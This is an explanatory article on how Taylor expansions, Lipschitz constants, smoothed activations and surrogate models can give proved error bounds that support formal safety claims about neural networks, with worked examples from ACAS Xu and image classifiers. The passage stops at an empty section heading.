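# Local Polynomial and Surrogate Approximations of Neural Networks as Support for Safety Claims

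## What a safety claim needs from a local approximation

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the overall shape of the chain, and training adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting network can work very well and still be too complicated to reason about directly. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the yearly contest between programs that prove or refute properties of networks, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note that such systems "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior".

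Finding the highest point of a parabola on an interval is easy, but finding the highest output of a large neural network is generally intractable. One response is to analyze a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the network such as a polynomial, a pair of straight lines that enclose the output, or a small model fitted to the network's answers. A surrogate meant to match the network only on a small set of inputs, usually around one point, is a local approximation. The aircraft or car still runs on the network, so a fact about the surrogate is useful as safety evidence only if it supports a conclusion about the network. Judging whether it does requires knowing how far apart the two functions can be, at which inputs, and how this was established.

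### The network as a function

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from an early prototype. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

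Between input and output lie six hidden layers with 300 units in all. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. For a whole layer this reads

v_new = σ(W v_old + b),

where W holds the weights, b the constants, and σ is the activation function. The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU, which is max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone, turns negative ones into zero, and has a kink at zero. Other networks use smooth curves such as tanh. Without activation functions the layers would collapse into a single linear function. Even with them, a network can compute something simpler than its wiring suggests. Katz and colleagues draw one with two hidden ReLU units whose output always equals its input, because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Trained networks rarely reduce to anything so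 neat.

Three quantities describe how such a function changes. Take one output f and inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per input:

∇f = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ).

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, with entries

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

and it measures how fast the slopes themselves change, which is to say how curved the function is. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest rate at which the output can change per unit of change in the input. For any two inputs x and y in the region,

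|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the slope at 0.5 is 1, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, and L is 2, the steepest slope in the interval. The gradient and Hessian at a point describe the function at that point only. The Lipschitz constant covers the whole region, and a ReLU network has one even though its gradient does not exist at the kinks.

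### Claims about every input in a region

A safety claim is a property that must hold at every input in a stated region. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, write it as J(f(x)) ≤ 0 for all x in X, where X is the region and J is a number computed from the network's output that is positive when the property is violated. In one ACAS Xu claim, for example, X contains every situation in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. The score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1500 in that region, so J is the score minus 1500. Katz and colleagues proved the claim for 41 of the 45 networks, and their attempts on the other four timed out.

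Claims about image classifiers can also be written as upper limits on a number. Such a claim requires that every image within a small distance of a correctly labelled image keep the same label. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) expresses this by subtracting the correct label's score from each other label's score. The claim holds if all of these differences stay below zero across the whole region.

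Verification programs read such claims in a common language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines its current version. A typical file lists bounds on the inputs and bounds on the outputs. In the competition, the file describes a violation of the claim, and a program proves the claim by showing that no input satisfies that description.

A precisely stated property may still be the wrong one. A second ACAS Xu claim required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score of the five advisories for the same distant, slow intruder. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

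An approximation, like a safety claim, needs a stated region. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) point out in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* that we can't judge how well the line y = x models sin x without specifying a range of x. The two differ by less than 0.0002 at x = 0.1 but by about 2.86 at x = 3.

### The transfer rule

Let f be the network's output and g the approximation. The remainder at an input x is f(x) − g(x). Suppose that someone has proved that the remainder is at most e in size at every input in the region. Then f(x) ≤ g(x) + e throughout. Suppose also that the claim sets a limit c and that g never rises above c − m, where m is the margin. Putting the two together,

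f(x) ≤ c − m + e,

which is below c whenever m is greater than e. So if the approximation meets the claim with a margin larger than the worst possible error, the network meets it too.

Suppose a network's output must not exceed 1.00 in a region, and the surrogate never exceeds 0.70 there, which leaves a margin of 0.30. With a proved error bound of 0.20, the network's output can reach 0.90 at most, so the safety claim holds. With a proved error bound of 0.40, the output is only guaranteed to stay at or below 1.10, so the claim is neither proved nor disproved. A network that peaks at 0.72 and one that peaks at 1.05 could both have this surrogate and error bound, but only the first is safe.

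One way to refute the claim that the network's output stays at or below 1.00 in the region is to run the network and find an input there where the output exceeds 1.00. Another is to find an input in the region where the surrogate exceeds 1.00 by more than the error bound. For example, if the surrogate's value is 1.50 and its error is at most 0.40, the network's output is at least 1.10. If neither method refutes the claim, the remaining options are to tighten the error bound or shrink the region.

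In the competition, Ladner and colleagues give a program 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a correct refutation, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When programs disagree, the one that reported a violation must produce an input that the organisers can check.

An error bound can support a claim even if it is well above the true error, as long as it is tight enough to prove that claim. *The Error in the Taylor Polynomial Approximations*, a section of a University of British Columbia calculus text, approximates e^0.1 by 1 and proves that the error is below 0.3. The true error is about 0.105. The bound is enough to prove that e^0.1 is below 1.5, since 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, but not that it is below 1.2, although that is also true.

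Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, applied the rule to 27 of the ACAS Xu networks. For each one, they built a much smaller network with two hidden layers of ten units and computed an upper bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. They widened the set of forbidden outputs by that bound and checked the small network against the widened set. The safety claim was that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Checks on the small networks showed that 18 of the original networks were safe and left 9 uncertain. Checks on the original networks showed that 6 of those 9 were safe and 3 were not.

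Their figures also show that even a small error must be compared with a safety margin. One network with an error bound of 0.0254 was found safe, while another with a bound of only 0.0018 was correctly left uncertain, because the original was unsafe. Verification took 463 seconds for one original network and 0.19 seconds for its replacement, but these times cover only the verification step. The error bound comes from analysing a merged network that contains the original in full.

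### Average error and worst-case error

The e in the transfer rule is a worst-case error, the largest gap between the network and the approximation anywhere in the region. People who build surrogates more often report an average error, which is the mean of the pointwise errors (the gaps at single inputs) over some collection of inputs. A low average barely constrains the worst case. If a surrogate is exact on 999 inputs and wrong by 10 on one, its mean error over the 1,000 is 0.01. That is well below the margin of 0.30 above, but at that one input the network's output could be 10.70 against a limit of 1.00.

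Gaps like this also occur in ordinary training. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to a known wavy function of one variable, using 1,000 samples drawn uniformly at random. Here the network is the surrogate for the function. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. The large errors occurred in narrow parts of the input range, so they had little effect on the average.

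Reporting the largest error found in testing is better than reporting the mean, but that error is only a lower bound on the worst case, since an untested input may produce a larger one. Tests of the network itself have the same limitation. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to prove that no fault exists, because the inputs vary continuously and any finite set of tests leaves some of them untested.

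### Four kinds of support

Evidence about the size of the error reaches a reader in four main forms, and they license quite different conclusions.

A proved bound, or sound bound, guarantees that the error stays within a stated amount at every input in the region, tested or not. The transfer rule requires a bound of this kind. Some methods combine the approximation and its error in a single function. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) construct a function that lies on or above the network throughout a ball around one input, so its maximum can be compared directly with the limit in the safety claim. The simplest such function uses only the output at the centre and the Lipschitz constant L. If the output at the centre is 0.50 and L is 4, then within a distance of 0.1 the network cannot exceed 0.50 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.90.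 Within a distance of 0.2 the bound is 1.30, which is still correct but cannot show that the output stays within a limit of 1.00. A sound bound that is too loose to settle the claim is called vacuous. Sharifi and Fazlyab observe that fast bounding methods tend to give vacuous bounds when the network is deep or the region is large.

An extrapolated error is inferred by assuming that a pattern in computed quantities continues. For example, *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024), which concerns networks that steer spacecraft and racing drones, approximates the final state of a flight with high-order Taylor polynomials. It recommends trusting them within a radius of convergence, the distance inside which adding ever more terms would drive the error to zero, and calls these radii "confidence bounds". But a radius of convergence does not by itself limit the error of a polynomial with finitely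 many terms, and estimating the radius from finitely many terms is itself an extrapolation. The estimated radius may be a sensible guide to where the polynomial works, but it cannot serve as e.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, the error stays within a limit on all but a small share of inputs, with a stated confidence. Li and colleagues derive a guarantee of this type by fitting a linear surrogate to random samples from the region. Suppose that in the running example the limit on the error is 0.20, the exempt share is 1% and the confidence is 99.9%. Since the surrogate's ceiling is 0.70, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the network stays at or below 0.90 on at least 99% of the region. The confidence is below 100% because an unrepresentative set of samples could have produced a wrong guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 1%, which could be anywhere in the region, and the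 percentage depends on how the samples were drawn. This may be enough if inputs in use arrive at random in the same way, but an adversary who can choose the inputs will look for ones in the exempt share.

Explanations with fidelity scores come from a different line of work, which aims to help people understand a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. It can show, for instance, which words in a message contributed to a classifier's prediction. Fidelity is how closely the simple model matches the network on those copies. LIME measures the mismatch by adding up the squared gaps, with more weight on copies closer to the original input. A good score therefore supports a statement about typical behaviour on the chosen sample, but one large gap can go unnoticed in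 the total, as the error of 10 did among the 1,000 inputs.

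## Checking for kinks, where Taylor expansions fail

The transfer rule requires a proved bound on the remainder. Taylor's theorem is the classical way to get one for polynomial approximations, but it applies only to functions that are smooth enough. ReLU networks are not, and standard software gives no warning when someone computes a Taylor expansion of one.

### The smoothness condition

Take a function f of one variable and a point a. The Taylor polynomial of order k at a is the polynomial of degree at most k that has the same value and the same first k derivatives as f at a. For k = 1 it is the tangent line. If f has a second derivative at every point of an interval containing a and x, Taylor's theorem gives

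f(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + ½ f″(ξ)(x − a)²

for some point ξ between a and x. Nobody needs to know where ξ is. If f″ is at most M in size on the whole interval, the tangent line is off by at most ½M(x − a)². The formula for order k involves derivative number k + 1, so that derivative must exist too. With several inputs, the gradient takes the place of f′ and the Hessian takes the place of f″.

The polynomial uses derivatives only at the point a, but the theorem's condition must hold at every point between a and x. Sharifi and Fazlyab, who bound networks with first-order expansions, therefore assume activation functions with continuous second derivatives, such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU). The absolute value of tanh's second derivative never exceeds 4/(3√3), about 0.77. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, because its slope jumps there from 0 to 1.

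A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show the damage:

f(x) = 50·max(0, x − 0.1).

The unit is off for every input up to 0.1, so the function is flat around x = 0. Every derivative there is zero, and the Taylor polynomial of any order is the constant 0. Yet f(0.2) = 50 × 0.1 = 5. Suppose a safety claim limits the output to 1.00 for all inputs within 0.2 of zero. The polynomial stays 1.00 below this limit, but the network exceeds it by 4.

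The Lipschitz constant of f is 50, so the simpler bound from the previous section still holds. Within 0.2 of zero, the output cannot exceed 0 + 50 × 0.2 = 10, which is twice the true maximum.

### The zero-Hessian trap

Machine-learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the network. For a ReLU unit, the software uses a slope of 1 where the pre-activation (the weighted sum plus constant that goes into the activation function) is positive and 0 where it is negative. Both slopes are constants, so their derivatives are zero, and so is every second-derivative term that the chain rule produces. Every entry in the Hessian of a ReLU network is therefore zero, except on a set of inputs with no volume.

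Taylor's bound needs an M that also holds at the kinks, where the second derivative does not exist. The zeros the software computed are correct at their own points, but a second derivative that is zero almost everywhere does not justify setting M = 0, which would wrongly imply that the tangent line has no error. In the example, the second derivative is zero on both sides of 0.1, but the slope jumps from 0 to 50 there.

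Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the missing curvature with a Dirac delta, an idealised spike of zero width and area 1. In this generalised sense, the second derivative of ReLU is a Dirac delta at zero. In the example, the spike is at 0.1 and its area is 50, the change in slope. If we computed the Hessian at a million random inputs, we would almost certainly miss the spike.

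The problem has already caused some methods for explaining networks to fail. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) wanted to measure how pairs of inputs act together, as "not" and "bad" do in a film review. Earlier methods based on the Hessian could not detect any interactions in a ReLU network, however strong.

A Hessian of all zeros is easy to notice, but many classifiers end in a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities, and their Hessians look normal. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, works out the derivatives for this case and finds that all the nonzero curvature comes from the softmax. The Hessian therefore leaves out every kink in the layers below. Checking the list of operations in the network is safer than inspecting its derivatives. ReLU, its variant leaky ReLU, and max-pooling, which passes on the largest of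 several values, all produce kinks.

### Inside one linear region

At any input, each unit in a ReLU network is either on, with a positive pre-activation, or off. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region, a convex shape with flat sides. Within a region, the network has no kinks and is a single linear function plus a constant. Its Hessian is therefore zero there, and a first-order Taylor expansion around a point inside the region equals the network exactly throughout that region.

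If the input region of a safety claim fits inside one linear region, the error bound e in the transfer rule is therefore zero. To check whether it fits, we need the distance from the central input to the nearest input at which some unit switches. Write zⱼ for the pre-activation of unit j and ∇zⱼ for its gradient with respect to the network's inputs. Within the region, zⱼ is itself linear, so it changes by at most ‖∇zⱼ‖ per unit of distance. It cannot reach zero before a distance of |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖. The radius of the largest ball in which no unit switches is the smallest of these distances:

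r = minⱼ |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖.

A unit whose gradient is zero has a constant pre-activation in the region, so it cannot switch there and drops out of the minimum.

Consider a network with two inputs and two units, whose output is max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂), where

z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 0.5.

At the origin, z₁ = −1 and its gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so the first unit switches at a distance of 1/5 = 0.2. The second has z₂ = 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, so it switches at a distance of 0.5. The radius is the smaller of the two, 0.2. The first unit switches closer to the origin even though its pre-activation is further from zero, because it changes five times as fast as the second unit's.

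Inside the ball, the first unit is off and the second is on, so the network computes exactly x₁ + 0.5 and its output cannot exceed 0.7. Outside the ball, the expansion can be wrong. At the point (0.18, 0.24), which is 0.3 from the origin, it gives 0.68, while the network outputs 1.18.

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) derives this radius for networks of any depth and mentions the version for other shapes. If each input can move independently by up to the same amount, the region is a box, and we divide by the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the gradient's length. For the first unit that gives 1/7, so the box can extend about 0.14 in each direction.

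The true linear ball can be larger than r, because a switch does not always produce a kink in the output. In the previous section's example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), both units switch at zero, so the formula gives a radius of 0 there, but the output is x everywhere. Such cancellation seems to be very rare in trained networks. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted switches and output kinks along 159,100 line segments, before and after training. The two counts agreed on all but six segments, where the change in slope was too small for their test to detect.

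### How large the regions are

The radius takes little computation to find for a small network, but it is usually tiny. Lee and colleagues measured it for a fully connected ReLU network with 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over the 10,000 test images, the median radius was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. No two test images shared a linear region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one of its 255 grey steps moves the image by about 0.0039, more than six times the median radius. A special training method raised the median to 0.0092 at the same accuracy. For colour photographs with about 270,000 input values, finding the radius required too much computation, so the researchers sampled gradients instead.

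Larger networks tend to have smaller regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained several networks on the same digits and found that the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. For 192 units, that is about 0.002 to 0.008.

Hanin and Rolnick's results on the total number of kinks are nonetheless reassuring. A network with N units could in principle have up to 2^N linear regions, and some specially constructed deep networks do have exponentially many. But Hanin and Rolnick proved that in randomly initialised networks the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to N. In their experiments, this number stayed close to N throughout training. When they added modest random noise to the weights of a network built to have exponentially many regions, most of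 the regions disappeared.

More recently, Özkan and Hirsch found that training reduced the number of kinks between inputs of the same class and increased it between inputs of different classes. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to classify breast masses as benign or malignant from medical records with 30 features. They counted the switches on straight lines between pairs of records held out of training. Before training, a line between two malignant cases crossed about 46 switches, and a line between a malignant and a benign case crossed about 71. Training reduced the first number by 24% and raised the second by 19%. It also reduced the number between two benign cases by 22%.

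The study covers one dataset and small networks, but the change went in the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. This matters for safety claims because many of them concern inputs near the border between two decisions, where a tangent line seems likely to fail soonest. After training, even a line between two cases of the same class crosses roughly 35 switches.

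When the input region spans several linear regions, one option is to list them all. The network is linear on each one, so linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function over a flat-sided shape, finds its exact maximum there. The largest of these maxima determines whether the claim holds. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, built such lists for trained networks. Starting from one region, their program finds which units form its sides, crosses each side into a neighbouring region and repeats.

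They proved that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, so each step is manageable, but there can be too many steps. A network with five inputs and one layer of 16 units had about 6,900 regions, and one with four such layers had about 5 million. For a network with eight inputs and 128 units, trained on Californian house prices, they stopped the search at 8 million regions. These counts are for the whole input space, and a small part of it contains fewer regions, but the growth explains why exact listing is practical only for small networks or small parts of the input space.

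Sampling is a poor substitute for the list. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) maps the regions of networks with two inputs by running a grid of points through them and grouping the points that share a pattern. This gives a useful picture but misses any region that lies between grid points.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Since the kinks cause the trouble, the obvious repair is to round them off. Softplus with sharpness b is

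s(x) = (1/b) ln(1 + e^(bx)).

Softplus with sharpness parameter b has derivatives of every order and approaches ReLU as b grows. Janizek and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in trained networks, without retraining, so that the networks' second derivatives would be informative. Whether this replacement can also support a safety claim depends on a tradeoff between two quantities.

The parameter b affects both the gap between softplus and ReLU and the curvature of softplus. Softplus exceeds ReLU by (1/b) ln(1 + e^(−b|x|)), which is largest at x = 0, where it equals ln 2 / b. The slope of softplus is p = 1/(1 + e^(−bx)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the second derivative of softplus is b·p(1 − p). This is also largest at x = 0, where p = ½ and the curvature is b/4, the value Dombrowski and colleagues use in their bound on the Hessian. Multiplying b by ten therefore makes the maximum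 gap ten times smaller and the maximum curvature ten times larger.

In the example 50·max(0, x − 0.1), the output weight multiplies both quantities by 50. The last two columns of the table show the result when a tangent line at 0 is used for inputs up to 0.2 away.

| Sharpness b | Gap per unit, ln 2 / b | Curvature per unit, b/4 | Gap in the output | Bound on the tangent line's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
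| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 34.7 | 0.25 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 0.35 | 25 | 25.3 |

The error bound for the tangent line is ½ × 50 × (b/4) × 0.2². This only covers the distance between the line and the smoothed network, so the e in the transfer rule must also include the gap between the smoothed and original networks. The total is smallest when b is about 12, and even then it is 5.9. The original network's output only ranges from 0 to 5 on this interval, so the bound is too loose to describe the network's shape.

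Shrinking the region reduces the error less than it would for a smooth network. With the best b for each distance r, the total error is about 0.59 × 50 × r, so halving the distance halves the error. For a function with fixed curvature, halving the distance would cut the tangent line's error to a quarter. The error from smoothing a kink and then expanding around it shrinks no faster than a Lipschitz bound.

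If raising any unit's output can only raise the network's output, an upper limit proved for the smoothed example also holds for the original without correcting for the gap, because softplus lies above ReLU. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights, so in general the gap can make the smoothed network's output either higher or lower than the original's.

The gap also builds up from layer to layer. If a unit in the second layer receives 20 values with a weight of 0.5 each and b = 10, its input can shift by up to 20 × 0.5 × 0.069 = 0.69 before the unit adds a gap of its own. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* that a chain of n softplus units with an input of 0 returns ln(n + 1)/b, while a chain of ReLU units returns 0. For ten units and b = 10, that is 0.24. They subtract ln 2 / b from softplus so that it passes through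 zero, which keeps the chain at 0. But the largest gap per unit is still ln 2 / b, because the lowered curve now falls below ReLU at inputs far from zero.

Any other smooth curve faces the same trade-off. Its slope must rise from near 0 to near 1 around the kink, and the closer the curve follows ReLU, the narrower the interval over which the slope can rise. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, proves that the maximum curvature must grow without limit for any family of smooth activation functions that converges to ReLU. The paper is about changes to a network's weights during training, but this part of the argument concerns only the activation function, so it holds for changes in the input too. Katende also criticises the practice of proving a smoothness bound for the surrogate and then informally reading it as a statement about the ReLU network.

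Smoothing is adequate when someone can check the result on the original network. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes a search for images altered so that a classifier's output stays nearly the same but its explanation becomes misleading. The search needs second derivatives, so the researchers ran it on a softplus version of the network and then tested each resulting image on the ReLU original. Testing individual images this way can't establish a claim about every input in a region.

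One can also approximate ReLU by a polynomial without smoothing it first. *AMITE* (Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj, 2020) derives polynomials for ReLU from an integral over a chosen range, with an exact formula for the error, so it needs no derivative at the kink. Linear relaxations, which enclose ReLU between two straight lines on an interval, don't need one either.

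## Bounding the error of a Taylor expansion in a smooth network

Taylor's theorem applies everywhere in a network built from smooth activation functions such as tanh. Most of the work is finding a useful bound on the network's derivatives across the whole input region. Entesari and Fazlyab use such bounds to derive three upper bounds on a network's output, each using one more order of derivative at the centre of the region than the last. The extra derivatives tighten the bound in a small region but can loosen it in a large one.

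### Three upper bounds on a ball

Let the region be a ball of radius r around an input c. Three constants limit how the network f can behave anywhere in the ball:

- L, the Lipschitz constant of f, limits the slope.
- M, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, limits the curvature.
- T, the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, limits how fast the curvature changes.

The zeroth-order bound is the familiar Lipschitz bound, which uses only the value at c:

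f(x) ≤ f(c) + Lr.

The first-order bound adds the gradient at c. Follow a straight line from c to any input x in the ball. At the start, the slope along the line is at most ‖∇f(c)‖, the length of the gradient. It can rise by at most M per unit of distance, so at distance s it is at most ‖∇f(c)‖ + Ms. Adding up these slopes from s = 0 to s = r gives

f(x) ≤ f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖r + ½Mr².

The first two terms are the highest value that the tangent plane reaches on the ball, and the third bounds its remainder.

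The second-order bound applies the same reasoning to the curvature. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c, which is the curvature in the direction where f bends upward most. At distance s the curvature along the line is at most λ + Ts. Adding this up once limits the slope, and adding it up again limits the output:

f(x) ≤ f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖r + ½λ⁺r² + ⅙Tr³.

Here λ⁺ = max(λ, 0). The zero is needed because x can be anywhere in the ball, and if λ is negative, the curvature term is largest at the centre, where it equals zero.

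The remainder is now cubic in r, so halving r cuts it to an eighth. The full bound improves more slowly because it maximizes each term separately. If the gradient and the strongest upward curvature point in different directions, no single input reaches both maxima, and the resulting excess shrinks only with r². Entesari and Fazlyab considered solving for the joint maximum numerically, but found the gains modest for the extra computation.

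Higher-order bounds also require more smoothness. The first-order bound requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and the second-order bound requires a limit on how fast the Hessian changes. The activation function ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 for negative ones, has a continuous slope at zero, but its second derivative jumps there from 1 to 0. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) point out in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the gradient of an ELU network still changes at a limited rate. The first-order bound therefore holds for ELU networks, but the second-order bound does not.

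### A worked example

Suppose a safety claim requires f to stay below 0 on the ball, and the network's value at the centre is −1. The gradient there has length 2 and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 5. The constants are L = 10, M = 20 and T = 60.

The table shows the result of applying the transfer rule to each approximation for r = 0.25, with a limit of 0. For the quadratic, the highest value is itself an upper bound, because it is the sum of the separate maxima.

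| Approximation | Highest value | Margin | Error bound | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (zeroth order) | −1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Tangent plane (first order) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Quadratic (second order) | −0.344 | 0.344 | 0.156 | −0.1875 |

Only the second-order bound proves the claim. Its margin is the smallest of the three, but its error bound has fallen by much more than its margin. The zeroth-order bound can prove the claim up to a radius of 0.10, the first-order bound up to 0.23 and the second-order bound up to 0.28.

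At r = 1 the order reverses. The zeroth-, first- and second-order bounds are 9, 11 and 13.5, so the zeroth-order bound is the tightest, although none proves the claim. The first-order bound is looser because it allows the slope to rise from 2 to 22 by the edge of the ball, even though L = 10 limits it to 10. Similarly, the second-order bound allows the curvature to rise from 5 to 65, even though M = 20 limits it to 20.

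To find where the first-order bound becomes tighter than the zeroth-order one, cancel the terms they share and solve for r:

r ≤ 2(L − ‖∇f(c)‖)/M.

In the example this is 2 × 8/20 = 0.8. The second-order bound is at least as tight as the first-order one when

r ≤ 3(M − λ⁺)/T,

which is 3 × 15/60 = 0.75. Extra derivatives help most when the network is much flatter and straighter at c than its worst-case constants allow.

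All three bounds are sound, so the smallest is too. Computing the second-order bound already requires the numbers used in the other two, and Entesari and Fazlyab always take the minimum. The same constants imply an even tighter bound. If we let the slope rise from 2 to 10 and then hold it there, the bound at r = 1 is 7.4, below all three.

We can sometimes use the same constants to refute a claim. If we move a distance r from c along the gradient, the output is at least f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖r − ½Mr². In the example this lower bound never exceeds −0.9, so it does not refute the claim. If f(c) were −0.05, however, the output after a step of 0.1 would be at least 0.05, which would violate the claim.

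Entesari and colleagues tried proofs and refutations together on a six-layer network that classifies small colour photographs. The network labelled 56.19% of the test images correctly. They proved that 47.16% of the images kept their correct label under every change of length up to 36/255, and that 6.45% lost it under some such change. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary search for nearby misclassified images lowered the upper figure to 48.46%, so the curvature bound was less effective for refutation than running the network on nearby images.

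### Computing the constants layer by layer

Researchers derive L, M and T from the weights because they can't check every input. A weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its norm, ‖W‖, and an activation function can multiply a change by at most its steepest slope. The simplest way to get a sound value for L is to multiply these factors over all layers.

The other two constants follow from the chain rule. Suppose that u is the part of the network computed so far and v is the next layer, so that the new output is v(u(x)). If each has a single input and output, the constants combine as follows:

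L_new = L_v L_u

M_new = M_v L_u² + L_v M_u

T_new = T_v L_u³ + 3M_v L_u M_u + L_v T_u.

In 2024, Entesari and colleagues proved a version of the second rule for layers of any width, and in 2026 Entesari and Fazlyab added one for the third. With many units per layer, the rule for T also sums contributions from individual units. The calculation takes one pass through the network, starting at the first layer.

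Consider a chain of layers with one unit each, where every layer computes tanh(2x). The slope of a single layer is at most 2, its second derivative at most 3.1 and its third derivative at most 16. The rules give:

| Layers | L | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.5 | 217 |
| 3 | 8 | 86 | 2,140 |
| 4 | 16 | 370 | 18,800 |

As layers are added, the constants for higher derivatives grow faster than those for lower ones, so the region where the second-order bound is the best choice shrinks. The radius below which it is tighter than the first-order bound is at most 3M/T, which is 0.58 for one layer and 0.06 for four.

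Some of the growth is real, since a deeper chain can be steeper and more curved, but some comes from looseness in the rule. For two layers, the rule gives 18.5, while the largest second derivative is about 13.3. The rule combines a layer's steepest slope with its strongest curvature, but tanh is steepest at zero, where its curvature is zero. Each additional layer adds another such mismatch.

Wide layers add a second source of slack in the bound. Suppose the first weight matrix triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, while the next matrix triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each matrix has a norm of 3, so the product of the norms is 9. But applying both matrices triples each coordinate once, so no vector grows by more than a factor of 3.

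These constants concern changes in the input. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (Patil, Fallin and colleagues, 2025) derives similar layerwise products for changes in the weights. These products are useful for controllers that keep learning in operation, but they don't bound the error over an input region.

### How loose the bounds become in trained networks

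Singla and Feizi (2020) gave the first provable curvature bounds for deep networks in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the Hessian as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Three factors limit the size of each term: the square of the rate at which the layer's pre-activations respond to the input, the largest second derivative of the activation function, and the largest rate at which the output responds to a unit in that layer. They bounded the first factor by a product of weight norms and warned that this bound would probably be loose for very deep networks.

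Their measurements show how quickly the proved bound on curvature becomes loose. They trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer on handwritten digits and compared the bound with the largest curvature they found at test images, averaged over pairs of classes.

| Layers | Largest curvature found | Proved bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 |

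The ratios may overstate the slack by an unknown amount, because the true maximum may be higher than the largest value found. Still, the slack severely limited what the bound could prove. For networks with ordinary training, the average radius within which Singla and Feizi could guarantee an image's label was 0.485 with two layers, 0.069 with three and 0.0045 with four. CROWN, a method that bounds the network above and below by linear functions, gave 0.284, 0.246 and 0.195 for the same networks, so its radius at four layers was more than forty times larger.

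Low curvature reverses this result. When Singla and Feizi penalised the curvature bound during training, the bound for a four-layer network fell from 343,582 to 10.2, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.8%. Their method then guaranteed an average radius of 1.06, compared with 0.40 for CROWN. A Taylor bound can therefore work well on a four-layer network, but perhaps not on one trained without regard to curvature.

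### Tightening the constants

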